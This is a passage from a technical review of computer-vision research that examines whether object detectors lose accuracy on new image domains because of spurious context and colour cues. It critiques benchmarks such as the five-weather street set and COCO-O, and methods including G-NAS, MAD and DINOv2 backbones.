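| Shrunken objects | 90.3 | −21% |
| Rotated objects | 89.9 | −18% |
| Moved objects | 90.0 | −19% |
| Noise backgrounds | 90.4 | −22% |

Retraining with natural backgrounds or any of the four changes to the objects raised AP on ordinary photographs by 1.1 to 2.6 points, and retraining with noise backgrounds raised it by 2.7. These results do not show that weaker reliance on context caused the gains. Shrinking or rotating an object leaves it in its own scene, yet it helped at least as much as a new natural background, so greater variety of any kind may have been enough. The retrained detectors also saw 9% more images in each pass through the data, and they were not compared with detectors trained on 11,000 additional unaltered images.

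On new natural backgrounds, the retrained detector kept 34.6% of its AP without added training images. Adding natural backgrounds to the training set raised this to 38.5%, and the other changes raised it to at most 35.8%. Training on new backgrounds therefore helped specifically with new backgrounds, but most of the loss remained. It is unclear why the loss was so much larger than in the main test, where YOLO26M kept 93% of its AP.

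Zlotnikov and colleagues also report that training on natural backgrounds transferred best to other changes, with an average score 11.3 points higher than that of the detector without added images. But the average for the detector without added images includes its very low score on natural backgrounds, while the other average leaves that test out. On the four tests included in both averages, the score rises only from 87.2% to 88.0%.

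### Open-vocabulary detectors

Open-vocabulary detectors take an object's name or description as text, so they aren't limited to a fixed list of classes. They train on much larger and more varied data, which might weaken their reliance on particular scenes.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Beyond Contrast*, gave each of 10,578 images three new backgrounds, such as skies and natural landscapes. AP fell from 19.1 to 16.8 for the detector GLIP-T and from 22.7 to 20.1 for FIBER-B. The original images made up a quarter of the altered test set, so the drop on the new backgrounds alone was probably larger, at roughly 3 points for each detector. Some of this drop may not reflect detector errors, because these detectors search for objects that match a description, and a new background can change the right answer if the description mentions the surroundings.

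Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the detectors on images that showed the same objects against different backgrounds. This raised accuracy a lot, and GLIP-T then lost only 0.4 points on the altered test set. But FIBER-B lost 4.5 points, from 37.6 to 33.1, a slightly larger share of its score than before the fine-tuning.

Unusual objects in familiar scenes were less of a problem in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), which used an image generator to insert strange objects into street photographs. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO missed 14% of the real objects in the original photographs and 16% of the generated ones. With the prompt "something on the street", it missed 44% and 54% respectively. The object's position and the prompt's wording affected detection more than the type of object did.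 But position also affects distance and lighting, and such general prompts do not test whether a detector can name the class of an object in an odd place.

Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, replaced one object in each of 97,722 COCO images with a generated object of a random class. In 1,000 human-checked images, Grounding DINO found 38.7% of the generated objects and YOLOv8x found 67.9%. They do not report these figures separately for objects that fit the scene and objects that don't, so poor image quality could explain many of the misses. For the finished dataset, they kept only images in which YOLOv8x had found the new object, so tests on it may underestimate how often unusual context causes a detector to miss an object.

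*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) sorted real photographs instead of editing them, and asked multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, whether an object was present. When a fire hydrant was present, Llama-3.2 recognised it in 96% of street scenes and 83% of pictures with unusual surroundings. It also reported a hydrant seven times as often in street scenes without one as in random images without one. In ContextShift, by contrast, unfamiliar context mainly made detectors miss objects. The empty background in detectors' training images may explain the difference, but the models and tests differ in many other ways.

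### The missing experiment on simplicity

These tests show that detectors rely on context, and that at least one detector relied on colour when it was a strong cue in the training data. They do not show why, because none of them varied how simple the cue was. No published experiment on object detectors appears to have changed how easy a cue was to learn while keeping it equally reliable.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained classifiers on images in which several cues predicted the label equally well. The classifiers relied more on some cues than others, for example more on colour than on orientation. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann and colleagues found that a common convolutional classifier relied more on a feature that covered more pixels, even when it was less predictive.

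A similar experiment on detectors could use the markers described earlier, with plain squares in one version and tiled squares in the other. The experimenter should also put markers in empty places, so that a marker helps distinguish a truck from a bus but doesn't indicate that a vehicle is there. Varying the size of the plain squares could test availability separately.

The dataset in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) would be a convenient starting point. It places pictures of clothing at random positions on photographs and records their outlines, from which bounding boxes are easy to calculate. Its misleading cues are a coloured patch, the background and an overall tint, and each can match the class equally often. However, these cues differ in size and position as well as complexity, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of simplicity.

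The markers should be equally reliable throughout training. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) trained a small convolutional network to recognise shapes when texture usually matched the shape. When the two conflicted, its accuracy was 5.6%, compared with 81.2% if training began with random textures. A change in reliability during training could therefore hide the effect of simplicity. The experimenter should also train some detectors from random weights, because a pretrained backbone may already represent colour better than the arrangement of tiles.

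An experimenter who swaps the markers in test images should record the logits as well as the predicted class, as Shah and colleagues did when they scrambled features. Swapping a marker that the detector relies on can change the logits without changing the predicted class.

The account based on usefulness predicts that, if trucks and buses are equally common, a marker that is right 90% of the time should shift the logit for "truck" against "bus" by 2.2 in one direction or the other, whether the marker is plain or tiled. If a clear truck contributes 6 to the logit, a misleading marker reduces the total to 3.8, and the detector still gives "truck" a probability of 98%. If a blurred truck contributes only 1, the same marker reduces the total to −1.2, and the probability falls to 23%. Swapping the markers should therefore change the predicted class mainly for unclear vehicles, and equally often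 with plain and tiled markers.

If simplicity bias is important, the plain squares should cause more errors than the tiled ones, including on clear vehicles. Removing the markers would then test for gradient starvation. A detector trained with plain squares should recognise unmarked trucks less well than either one trained with tiled markers or one trained with markers unrelated to the class.

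## How much of the failure on new data comes from spurious correlations

Detectors' reliance on context and colour explains their failures on new data only if the correlation between these non-causal features and the label also changes in the new domain (the fourth premise). Wu and colleagues infer this change from a fall in accuracy, but many other differences between domains can also lower accuracy.

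### The five-weather street benchmark

Wu and Deng (2022), in *Single-Domain Generalized Object Detection in Urban Scene via Cyclic-Disentangled Self-Distillation*, introduced the benchmark on which researchers usually make this argument, the five street domains described earlier with training only on sunny days. Most of the images come from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos recorded mainly in the United States. The scores are those that Wu and colleagues print for a plain Faster R-CNN, most of which they took from earlier papers:

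| Domain | Images | Origin | mAP | Share of sunny score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day (test) | 8,313 | BDD100K | 51.1 | 100% |
| Fog by day | 3,775 | Foggy Cityscapes and Adverse-Weather | 31.9 | 62% |
| Rain at dusk | 3,501 | rendered from BDD100K | 26.6 | 52% |
| Clear night | 26,158 | BDD100K | 33.5 | 66% |
| Rain at night | 2,494 | rendered from BDD100K | 14.5 | 28% |

Newer detectors score much higher. *GIFT* (2026) reports 58.3 in fog and 65.9 in rain at dusk, and *RT-SDGOD* (2026) reports an average of 54.4 over all five domains for a real-time detector.

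Wu and colleagues suggest that a detector relying on the colour of cars may do badly at night, when colour is hard to see. They did not measure how often particular colours occur with cars in each domain. Darkness may also make a cue useless without making it misleading. If every vehicle looks dark grey, a detector that used white paint to recognise trucks loses some evidence, even if trucks are white as often as before.

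### What else changes with the weather

Kennerley, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *2PCNet* that night images have low contrast, glare, noise, blur and uneven lighting. They found that glare and noise easily overwhelm the features of small objects. In rain, wet roads reflect vehicle lights and change how objects look. *Language-Driven Dual Style Mixing for Single-Domain Generalized Object Detection* (2025) adds that some rainy night images were taken facing directly into high-beam headlights, which overexpose the picture and destroy detail.

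Many of the foggy images are based on Cityscapes, which shows German cities, so the streets and perhaps the vehicles are different. Liu and colleagues note that the foggy set mixes real and synthetic fog. The annotations differ too. Cityscapes has no bounding boxes of its own, so researchers usually compute them from the outlines of objects. If one dataset's box covers only the visible half of a car and another's covers the whole car, the two boxes have an IoU of 0.5. A detector that learned one rule could score lower under the other without misidentifying anything.

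Night images are also hard to annotate, according to Kennerley and colleagues. If an annotator overlooks a dark car and a detector finds it, the correct detection counts as false.

These effects are uneven across classes. Faster R-CNN's AP for cars is almost the same in fog (49.7), in rain at dusk (50.1) and on clear nights (49.5). For trucks it is 23.2 in fog but 39.5 in rain at dusk, while for riders it is 35.5 in fog and 12.4 in rain at dusk. Differences between the datasets in vehicles, annotations or object size are a plausible explanation for these opposite changes. A general loss of visibility would not easily explain them.

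Rare classes make mAP less reliable because each class counts equally. Faster R-CNN scores 15.4 on motorcycles on clear nights but only 0.4 on rainy nights, which accounts for 2.1 points of the 19-point mAP gap between the two domains. A few objects can also change a class's score a lot. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) reports three runs of its method, DINO Teacher, on foggy street photographs from another dataset. AP for buses was 76.2, 89.2 and 100.0, while AP for cars stayed between 85.2 and 85.6.

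### Comparing with a detector trained on the new domain

A second detector, trained on labelled images from the new domain, helps to separate these causes. Let A be the first detector's score in its home domain and B its score in the new domain. Let C be the second detector's score in the new domain. Then

A − B = (A − C) + (C − B)

The first part, A − C, is the loss that remains even after training in the new domain. It mostly reflects harder images. The second part, C − B, is the loss that this training removes. It should include any harm from old correlations misleading the first detector, because the second detector has learned the new ones. But C − B also includes the benefit of learning what cars look like in the dark, so it is a rough upper limit on the harm from changed correlations.

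Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, the paper that introduced the dataset, provide the numbers for such a comparison. They trained Faster R-CNN on three sets of 30,000 images and scored it with the stricter COCO measure:

| Training images | Daytime test | Non-daytime test |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Non-daytime | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Random mix | 29.5 | 26.0 |

The detector trained on daytime images lost 7.0 points outside daytime. Training on non-daytime images recovered 1.7 points, about a quarter of the loss, and training on the random mix recovered 2.4, about a third. On these data, changed correlations probably caused at most a third of the drop, and possibly much less.

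The detector trained on non-daytime images scored slightly higher on daytime images than in its own domain, but 4.7 points lower on them than the detector trained on daytime images. Its unfamiliarity with daytime images lowered its accuracy, but those images were easier, so its score did not drop. The change in a detector's score between domains can therefore overstate or hide the accuracy it loses because the new domain is unfamiliar.

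Yu and colleagues also compared city streets with other scenes, where the background should change more than it does between day and night. A detector trained on city streets scored 29.5 on city streets and 26.5 on the other scenes. A detector trained on those other scenes scored only 24.3 there, so C − B is negative. A detector may learn more from city images, for example because they contain more objects. The random mix scored 26.6, only 0.1 more than training on city streets alone. This comparison gives no sign that unfamiliar backgrounds caused the drop.

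Other researchers found larger gaps between detectors trained on daytime images and those trained on night images. Kennerley and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on BDD100K night images and report 41.1 AP when it was trained on daytime images and 46.2 when it was trained on night images. On the stricter COCO measure, the scores were 22.1 and 23.9. *Bridging Day and Night* (Li, Tan and Tan, 2026) used smaller images and reports 13.75 and 17.86. Neither comparison includes the daytime detector's score on daytime images, so we can't calculate what share of its drop from day to night these gaps represent.

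In both comparisons, night training helped cars, buses and trucks much more than pedestrians and bicycles. In Kennerley and colleagues' results, it raised AP by 11.2 points for traffic lights, 7.0 for cars and 2.1 for pedestrians. Traffic lights and vehicle lamps look very different in the dark, so the detector may have gained mainly by learning the objects' new appearance, which would be a change in causal features rather than in their correlation with the background.

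### Why the comparison gives only a rough limit

Both detectors need the same architecture and training settings. Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2024) found in *Align and Distill* that published comparisons often don't meet this requirement. Several methods that adapt a detector using unlabelled images from the new domain had appeared to beat detectors trained on labelled images from that domain. When Kay and colleagues gave all the detectors the same settings, none of the existing methods beat the detectors trained on labelled images.

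The number of training images matters too. In *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2021), a detector trained on 5,027 labelled images from dawn and dusk scored about 10 mAP lower than an adapted detector that had also trained on more than 60,000 day and night images. The first detector's score was therefore not an upper limit, and using it as C would have made C − B far too small. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by using equally large training sets, although poor annotations of night images could still have lowered C.

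A large C − B does not establish that correlations changed, either. Foggy Cityscapes consists of ordinary Cityscapes photographs with artificial fog, so every car has the same road under it as in the clear version. In *Strong-Weak Distribution Alignment for Adaptive Object Detection* (2018), a detector trained on labelled foggy images scored 40.3 mAP. Another, trained on labelled clear images and unlabelled foggy ones with one part of the paper's method, scored 27.9. A changed link between objects and scenes cannot explain the 12.4-point gap, because the scenes are the same. But fog fades colours, so the link between a vehicle's visible colour and its class could still differ.

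The gap can be larger still when the whole look of the images changes. *A Free Lunch for Unsupervised Domain Adaptive Object Detection without Source Data* (2020) reports that a detector trained on *Sim10k*, a set of street images from a video game, reached an AP of 33.7 for cars in Cityscapes, compared with 58.5 for a detector trained on Cityscapes itself. The game differs from real streets in its textures, vehicles, layouts and annotations, so the comparison cannot separate errors caused by misleading backgrounds from errors caused by unfamiliar cars.

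Wu and colleagues give no scores on the five-weather benchmark for detectors trained on the four new domains. DINO Teacher reached 44.1 mAP on clear nights, compared with a baseline of 33.5, by learning from labels that a large pretrained network had added to unlabelled night images. The score of 44.1 is not an upper limit. The large network may also have improved the detector by day, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure how much of the original drop came from the change of domain.

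### COCO-O and effective robustness

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, tested detectors on more drastic changes. They searched the internet for pictures of the 80 COCO classes in six domains and collected 6,782 images. A Faster R-CNN that scored 37.4 mAP on ordinary COCO photographs averaged 16.4 on the new images:

| Domain | mAP |
|---|---|
| Bad weather | 25.1 |
| Paintings | 23.3 |
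| Handmade objects, such as toys and origami | 16.3 |
| Cartoons | 13.9 |
| Tattoos | 10.1 |
| Sketches | 9.8 |

A better detector usually scores higher on both kinds of image, so a high score on COCO-O may only reflect a high score on COCO. Effective robustness corrects for this. It is the accuracy on new data beyond what accuracy at home predicts. Mao and colleagues fitted a line to the results of 11 older detectors and define it as

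ER = mAP on COCO-O − 0.45 × mAP on COCO

DETR, for example, scored 42.0 on COCO and 17.1 on COCO-O. Both scores are slightly higher than Faster R-CNN's, but the line predicts 18.9 on COCO-O for DETR, so its effective robustness is −1.8. Faster R-CNN with a newer backbone, PVTv2-B2, scored 45.6 on COCO and 24.9 on COCO-O, and its COCO-O score is over 4 points above the line.

A detector with an effective robustness of zero still loses 55% of its mAP, since this is the normal loss for the detectors that define the line. The measure also doesn't identify the cause of a high or low value. The detectors with the best results in 2023 had trained on very large image collections, which Mao and colleagues warn may have included similar cartoons and sketches. If so, these domains were not really new to the detectors.

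COCO-O changes the objects as well as their surroundings. A tattoo of a dog is surrounded by skin instead of a lawn, and the dog itself is drawn in ink lines on a curved surface. Sketches lack texture and colour. *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2024) lists occlusion, blur, unusual poses, lighting and small objects among the other difficulties in COCO-O. Mao and colleagues did not measure how the correlation between objects and backgrounds changed, so we can only infer from the drop in performance that this change may have contributed.

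One experiment suggests that appearance matters a lot. Training Faster R-CNN on images with altered artistic styles raised its COCO-O score from 16.4 to 20.4 and lowered its COCO score by 0.7. Style transfer mainly changes textures and colours, but it also changes them in the background, so the experiment doesn't isolate how the detector recognises objects.

In June 2026, Zlotnikov and colleagues reported that the five detectors in ContextShift lost between 49.6% and 50.8% of their mAP on COCO-O. The same detectors differed much more when only the context changed, with misses rising by 23.5% for one and 71.8% for another. This suggests that unfamiliar context was not the main cause of the COCO-O drop, because the detectors that depend most on context should then have lost clearly more. It also suggests that the size of a drop is a poor measure of reliance on context. Five detectors are too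 few to rule out a contribution from context, though, since a detector that is weak on new backgrounds could be strong on sketches.

### New places for wildlife cameras

When wildlife cameras are placed at new sites, the background changes, but the animals are not replaced by drawings or hidden by fog. In Beery and colleagues' test, Faster R-CNN lost about 8% of its mAP at new sites, compared with 34% on clear nights in the street benchmark. The datasets and training differ too much for a direct comparison, but the small loss at new sites suggests that a new background alone need not cause a large failure.

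Here too, the drop could have causes other than a misleading correlation. A fixed camera photographs the same clearing repeatedly, so a link between a species and a clearing is likely. But new sites can also differ in lighting, distances and the numbers of each species.

A change in how common each species is can lower AP even if the detector treats every animal as before and neither the backgrounds nor its use of them changes. Suppose it recognises 90% of coyotes and mistakes 5% of other animals for coyotes. Among 100 coyotes and 100 other animals, it correctly detects 90 coyotes and mistakes 5 other animals for coyotes, so its precision is 95%. Among 20 coyotes and 180 other animals, it correctly detects 18 coyotes and makes 9 such mistakes, so its precision falls to 67%.

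Results on street images may also not hold in other settings. Kay and colleagues built a benchmark from sonar images of fish at a new river site, and adaptation methods ranked differently there than on street images.

### Measuring the changed correlation directly

A drop in accuracy cannot confirm the fourth premise, because weaker evidence of the object can have the same effect as a misleading background. In the earlier example with logits, a clear car on a lawn and a faint car on a road both received a probability of 50%, although only the lawn breaks the usual link between cars and roads.

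To test the premise, researchers need to measure how often the feature and the class occur together in each domain. In the white-truck experiment, the researchers set the share of white trucks themselves, so they knew this. Nobody appears to have measured it for the domains of the street benchmark. BDD100K would allow part of this measurement, because it has pixel labels for 10,000 images and tags for weather and time of day. A researcher could use these to count how many cars stand on a road by day and at night.

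The next step is to calculate how much of the drop the change explains. Suppose a detector finds 95% of cars on roads and 50% of cars elsewhere. In the home domain, 90% of cars are on roads, so it finds 90.5% of all cars. In a foggy new domain, only 60% are on roads, and the detector finds 68% of those and 48% of the others, or 60% overall. The total loss is 30.5 percentage points:

| Cars on roads | Detection rates | Cars found |
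|---|---|---|
| 90% | home | 90.5% |
| 60% | home | 77% |
| 90% | new | 66% |
| 60% | new | 60% |

Moving cars off the road lowers the detection rate by 13.5 points if calculated with the home detection rates, but by only 6 points with the lower rates in fog. The changed correlation therefore explains between 20% and 44% of the loss, depending on which change comes first in the calculation. Even this range assumes that the road itself causes the difference in detection. Cars away from roads may also be smaller or partly hidden, so the researcher should compare cars of similar size and visibility, or replace the road in the same image.

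## Training methods that aim to remove spurious correlations, and what their gains show

Several training methods aim to stop detectors from relying on non-causal features. The papers that propose them usually cite higher mAP in new domains as evidence of success, but a rise in mAP is as hard to interpret as a drop, which does not show what feature failed. The score would also rise if the detector had improved overall or handled dark and blurred images better.

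### What removing a shortcut should change

Take again the detector that finds 95% of cars on roads and 50% of cars elsewhere. In the home domain 90% of cars are on roads, and in the new domain 60% are. Suppose one training method makes the detector ignore the road, so that it finds 90% of cars everywhere. Another method makes it better in general, so that it finds 98% of cars on roads and 78% elsewhere:

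| Detector | Home domain | New domain | Loss when cars move off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 77% | 45 points |
| Ignores the road | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Better in general | 96% | 90% | 20 points |

The two methods get the same score in the new domain but different scores in the original domain, where the road was a useful cue. A detector that stops using that cue should do about as well in the original domain as before, or slightly worse.

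A large gain in the training domain therefore suggests that something other than the detector's reliance on the road has improved, but it doesn't rule out the simplicity explanation. If gradient starvation had kept the detector from learning what cars look like, a method that counters starvation could improve its recognition of cars in every domain even if it still used the road. The last row of the table would be consistent with that too. Measuring how much the detector still relies on the road requires an intervention, such as moving the same cars off the road.

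### Architecture search and the G-loss

Wu and colleagues designed G-NAS to counter the bias toward easy features. It combines a search for a better network architecture with an extra loss, the G-loss, based on the theory of gradient starvation.

The search covers only the prediction head, the part of Faster R-CNN that classifies proposals and corrects their boxes. The new head has one ordinary convolution followed by two cells, one of which shrinks the feature map. A cell is a small network of nodes, and each connection between nodes can use any of seven operations, including small and large convolutions, pooling, and copying the input unchanged. During the search, every connection computes all seven operations and takes a weighted sum of the results. Gradient descent adjusts these weights along with the rest of the network. The program then keeps the operation with the largest weight on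 each connection and trains the resulting detector from the start.

An architecture search normally chooses the architecture that does best on validation images. Wu and colleagues had validation images only from the sunny domain, which would have favoured architectures that do well in that domain, so they used the training loss instead. The training images are also sunny, so the G-loss has to steer the search toward architectures that work in other domains.

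The search favoured large convolutions and direct copies. Wu and colleagues suggest that large convolutions help the network learn difficult global features. They may, but they can also combine more of the background inside a proposal.

The G-loss is

L_g = ½‖ŷ₁‖² − ½‖ŷ₂‖²

where ŷ₁ contains the outputs of the classification head and ŷ₂ those of the box regression head. Training adds L_g, multiplied by a weight λ_g, to the usual detection losses. Wu and colleagues set λ_g to 1.

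The classification half is spectral decoupling, the penalty on squared logits that Pezeshki and colleagues derived from their theory. A weight of 1 makes this penalty very strong. With two classes, the loss for one example is lowest at a margin of 0.4, where the correct class has a probability of only 60%. With this benchmark's eight outputs (seven classes and background), that probability is about 25%. Low confidence doesn't necessarily lower mAP, which depends only on how the detections rank.

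The box regression half is harder to justify. For a single box number with output b and correct value y, the ordinary loss is ½(b − y)² when the error is below 1. Subtracting ½b² gives

½(b − y)² − ½b² = ½y² − yb

The squared terms in b cancel and leave a straight line, which has no minimum at the correct value. If y is 0.5, the loss keeps falling as the output moves past 0.5:

| Output b | Ordinary box loss | Box loss with the G-loss |
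|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0 | −0.125 |
| 1.0 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.625 |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | −2.5 |

A detector that minimised this formula would push its boxes ever further from the objects, and larger weights would make the problem worse. Yet Wu and colleagues report an average of 29.5 mAP on the new domains even with λ_g at 10, and a detection counts toward that score only if its IoU is above 0.5. Their code therefore probably computes something other than the printed formula. For example, it may average the squares over many outputs, which would weaken the box term. If averaging reduced that term's weight to 0.1, the loss would again have a minimum near the correct value, at 0.56 instead of 0.5.

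The instructions Wu and colleagues published with their code cover installation, data and training commands but do not explain the loss, so the only way to tell which version of the loss produced the results is to read its code. If the box term is weak, the G-loss is close to plain spectral decoupling.

### What the theorem assumes

Wu and colleagues support the G-loss with a theorem about infinitely wide networks, whose outputs are linear functions of the weights. They simplify by assuming one box per image and box errors between −1 and 1. They also assume that

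ŷ₁ = ψΘw₁ and ŷ₂ = ψΘw₂

where Θ lists the network's weights, ψ is a matrix that depends on the training images, and w₁ and w₂ are single numbers. The box output is then always the logit times a constant, c = w₂/w₁.

Let q again be the probability that the detector still gives to the wrong class in a training example. Under these assumptions, the gradient for q is

log((1 − q)/q) − q − c y₁y₂

where y₁ is the class label (+1 or −1) and y₂ the correct box value. The expression contains nothing from any other example. Wu and colleagues conclude that no feature can become dominant by shrinking the error on examples that other features would explain. Pezeshki and colleagues reached the same result for classifiers.

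The assumption that a proposal's logit determines its box correction does not hold for real detectors. Under that assumption, any two cars with the same logit would get the same box correction, even if one proposal was too far left and the other too far right. Faster R-CNN avoids this by computing logits and box corrections with separate weights in its last layer.

If the assumption held, it would also make the G-loss unnecessary. With b = cf, where f is the logit, the ordinary box loss is ½(cf − y₂)², which contains the term ½c²f². This term penalizes the squared logit, so it would separate the examples in the same way and give ordinary detectors the protection that the G-loss is supposed to add.

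The theorem also does not distinguish causal features from non-causal ones. At most, it shows that what the network learns from some examples will not stop it from learning from others. As in the earlier linear example, the penalty can shift weight from the road to the car only if some training images show one without the other.

### The gains of G-NAS

Wu and colleagues tested the search and the G-loss separately on the four new weather domains. Without the search, they used a randomly chosen architecture for the head:

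| Search | G-loss | Fog | Rain at dusk | Clear night | Rain at night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 32.3 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 14.8 | 27.0 |
| yes | no | 33.6 | 28.0 | 35.2 | 16.1 | 28.2 |
| no | yes | 34.6 | 31.9 | 40.7 | 17.0 | 31.1 |
| yes | yes | 36.4 | 35.1 | 45.0 | 17.4 | 33.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the G-loss, which adds 4.1 points without the search and 5.3 with it. The paper's text gives the gain with the search as 2.5 points, which does not match these scores. The version with neither the G-loss nor the search scores about the same as the published Faster R-CNN, which averages 26.6, so other differences in the code probably explain little of the improvement on new domains.

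Even a weight of 0.01 raised the average from 28.2 to 31.0. With two classes, a penalty this weak allows a margin of about 3.4, which corresponds to a probability of 97% for the right class. Weights above 1 gave lower scores than a weight of 1. The paper reports these comparisons only on the new domains, so the choice of weight may have depended on the test images, as it did when Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on coloured digits.

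On the sunny test images, G-NAS scores 58.4 mAP and the published Faster R-CNN scores 51.1. This 7.3-point gain is slightly larger than the average gain of 6.9 points on the new domains. Faster R-CNN's average score on the new domains is 52% of its sunny score. At the same ratio, G-NAS would score 30.4 there, so a proportional improvement would account for 3.8 of the 6.9 points.

This calculation depends heavily on the baseline. Liu and colleagues trained their own Faster R-CNN, which scores 56.2 on sunny images and 27.9 on average in the new domains. G-NAS beats that detector by only 2.2 points on sunny images and 5.6 in the new domains, which looks more like the removal of a shortcut. The file names in the released instructions also suggest that G-NAS uses a feature pyramid, which combines feature maps of different resolutions. If the published baseline lacked one, the pyramid could explain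 part of the gain on sunny images. The best comparison would be the same detector's score on sunny images with and without the G-loss, but the table above doesn't include it.

The gains by class don't fit well with Wu and colleagues' suggestion that detectors fail at night because they rely on the colour of cars. On clear nights, G-NAS raises AP over the published Faster R-CNN by 18.0 points for cars, but by 19.2 points for pedestrians, whose clothes vary widely in colour. AP rises by 7.0 points for trucks and 9.2 for buses.

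Even if the G-loss works exactly like spectral decoupling, its success would not show that gradient starvation was the problem. Puli and colleagues proposed the same penalty to counter the preference for large margins. A simpler possibility is that the penalty improves the detector's features in general, because keeping the margins small means that the detector continues to learn from examples it already gets right.

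Wu and colleagues also compared the network's features across domains by projecting them onto a few main directions. With the G-loss, the projected features looked more alike in different weather, and the researchers conclude that the features are causal because they are stable. But all five domains show streets, so a feature that responds to the road could be just as stable as one that responds to cars.

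### Gains where the scenes stay the same

MAD, the method of Xu and colleagues, trains a detector against domain classifiers, which are small networks that predict which domain an image came from using the detector's features. Training reverses the classifiers' gradient before it reaches the backbone, so the backbone learns features that make the domains harder to tell apart.

According to Xu and colleagues, a single classifier detects only the most obvious differences between domains, so MAD uses three, each with its own encoder that transforms the features first. One loss pushes the encoders' outputs apart so that the classifiers use different aspects of the features. Another requires that a decoder can reconstruct the original features, so that the encoders do not discard information. MAD applies this to both whole images and individual objects. It also varies the training images by randomising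 some of their frequencies.

Xu and colleagues' method, MAD, raised the mAP of a detector trained on Cityscapes and tested on Foggy Cityscapes from 27.2 to 38.6. A detector trained on labelled foggy images scored 41.8, so MAD closed 78% of the gap between the baseline and that detector. Randomising the images' frequencies without domain classifiers raised mAP to 34.1.

However, Foggy Cityscapes and Rain Cityscapes show the same scenes as Cityscapes, with artificial fog or rain. If MAD helped mainly by removing misleading links between objects and scenes, it should help more when the scenes change. The results for cars show the opposite:

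| Test images | Plain detector | MAD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain Cityscapes | 39.0 | 54.0 | 15.0 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 36.0 | 45.0 | 9.0 |
| PASCAL VOC | 62.0 | 67.6 | 5.6 |
| Sim10k | 39.2 | 43.2 | 4.0 |
| BDD100K | 41.3 | 42.4 | 1.1 |
| KITTI | 73.4 | 74.1 | 0.7 |

The two largest gains come from the two test sets with unchanged scenes, so MAD probably helps mostly by making the detector less sensitive to contrast, haze and similar properties of the whole image. These properties are non-causal, so the result is consistent with how Xu and colleagues describe their method, but it gives little support to the idea that detectors fail because they use roads as a cue for cars. However, the gains may be larger on these test sets because fog and rain left more accuracy to recover than a change of city did. Xu and colleagues report no scores on the training domain, so it is unclear how much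 of the gain is a general improvement in accuracy.

A later method from the same university is designed to find correlations within a single dataset. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting*, point out that domain classifiers normally receive one label per dataset. If most cars are white in every training dataset, colour does not help the classifier tell the datasets apart, so training does not push the backbone to discard it.

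One method splits the data by k-means clustering, which groups images or patches with similar features. It treats each cluster as a domain and trains the backbone to make the clusters hard to tell apart. It stores the cluster centres so that the domain labels stay consistent during training. In a trial on car photographs with known contexts, such as "on road" or "with people", each cluster consisted mostly of cars in one context.

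That trial used only cars, so the clusters could not separate one type of object from another. Patches of street images show cars, people, walls and sky, and clustering them could easily separate cars from walls. Making those clusters indistinguishable would remove information that the detector needs. The method cannot check whether a cluster reflects a causal or a non-causal feature.

Clustering also cannot help if every car in the training data is white. For this case, Zhang and colleagues add adversarial perturbations, which are tiny pixel changes chosen to mislead the network. They argue that these changes resemble non-causal features because both affect the prediction without affecting the correct label. But the changes are barely visible, so they will not turn a white car black. Zhang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks, but these results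 again do not show whether the detector relies less on colour.

### Constraints on altered images

The clearest sign of a removed shortcut comes from Liu and colleagues. They train Faster R-CNN on each image together with an altered copy. To change objects and background separately, they cut out the objects with Segment Anything, a general-purpose network that outlines objects. They then add three constraints:

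- The backbone's attention maps, which mark the most active regions, should mark the same regions in both versions.
- The class probabilities for the same proposal should agree.
- The average features of each class should be similar in both versions and different from those of other classes.

The table shows mAP at each stage:

| Training | Sunny | Clear night | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Faster R-CNN | 56.2 | 35.8 | 33.5 |
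| With altered images | 60.4 | 38.6 | 36.1 |
| With altered images and all three constraints | 58.6 | 40.8 | 39.6 |

The altered images alone raised all three scores, the home score most, as expected from a general improvement. Adding the constraints then lowered the home score by 1.8 points and raised the other two by 2.2 and 3.5, as expected if the detector stopped relying on a cue that is useful only on the home data.

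But another good explanation is that the alterations, which include blurring, colour shifts and conversion to grey, resemble some effects of fog and darkness. A detector that must give the same answer for a sharp image and a blurred one will rely less on fine detail, including causal features such as the spokes of a bicycle wheel. Relying less on these features would also lower accuracy on sunny images and raise it in fog. A researcher could distinguish between the explanations by applying the constraints to copies with new backgrounds but no blur or colour change.

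The constraint on attention maps had the largest effect, raising mAP by 2.0 points in fog. Liu and colleagues conclude that the scene does more harm than misleading properties of the objects do. But they tested the others only after adding this constraint, so the other two had less room to improve the score.

They also use the attention map to suppress background positions before the features reach the region proposal network. This does not remove the context, because the features at a car's own position already depend on a large area around it. The trained detector's attention maps look more focused on objects, but training directly rewarded stable maps, so the maps are weak evidence of what determines the predictions.

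### Replacing the backbone

By far the largest gain comes from a change that does not target shortcuts at all. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* proposes Cauvis, which adds about 100 trainable prompts and a small adapter to each layer of DINOv2, a large transformer trained on unlabelled images. DINOv2's own weights stay frozen, meaning that training does not change them. The paper also reports results for Faster R-CNN with a frozen DINOv2 backbone and no Cauvis:

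| Faster R-CNN | Sunny | Fog | Rain at dusk | Clear night | Rain at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backbone | 56.2 | 33.5 | 28.0 | 35.8 | 14.2 |
| DINOv2 | 72.6 | 50.6 | 59.0 | 55.4 | 43.4 |
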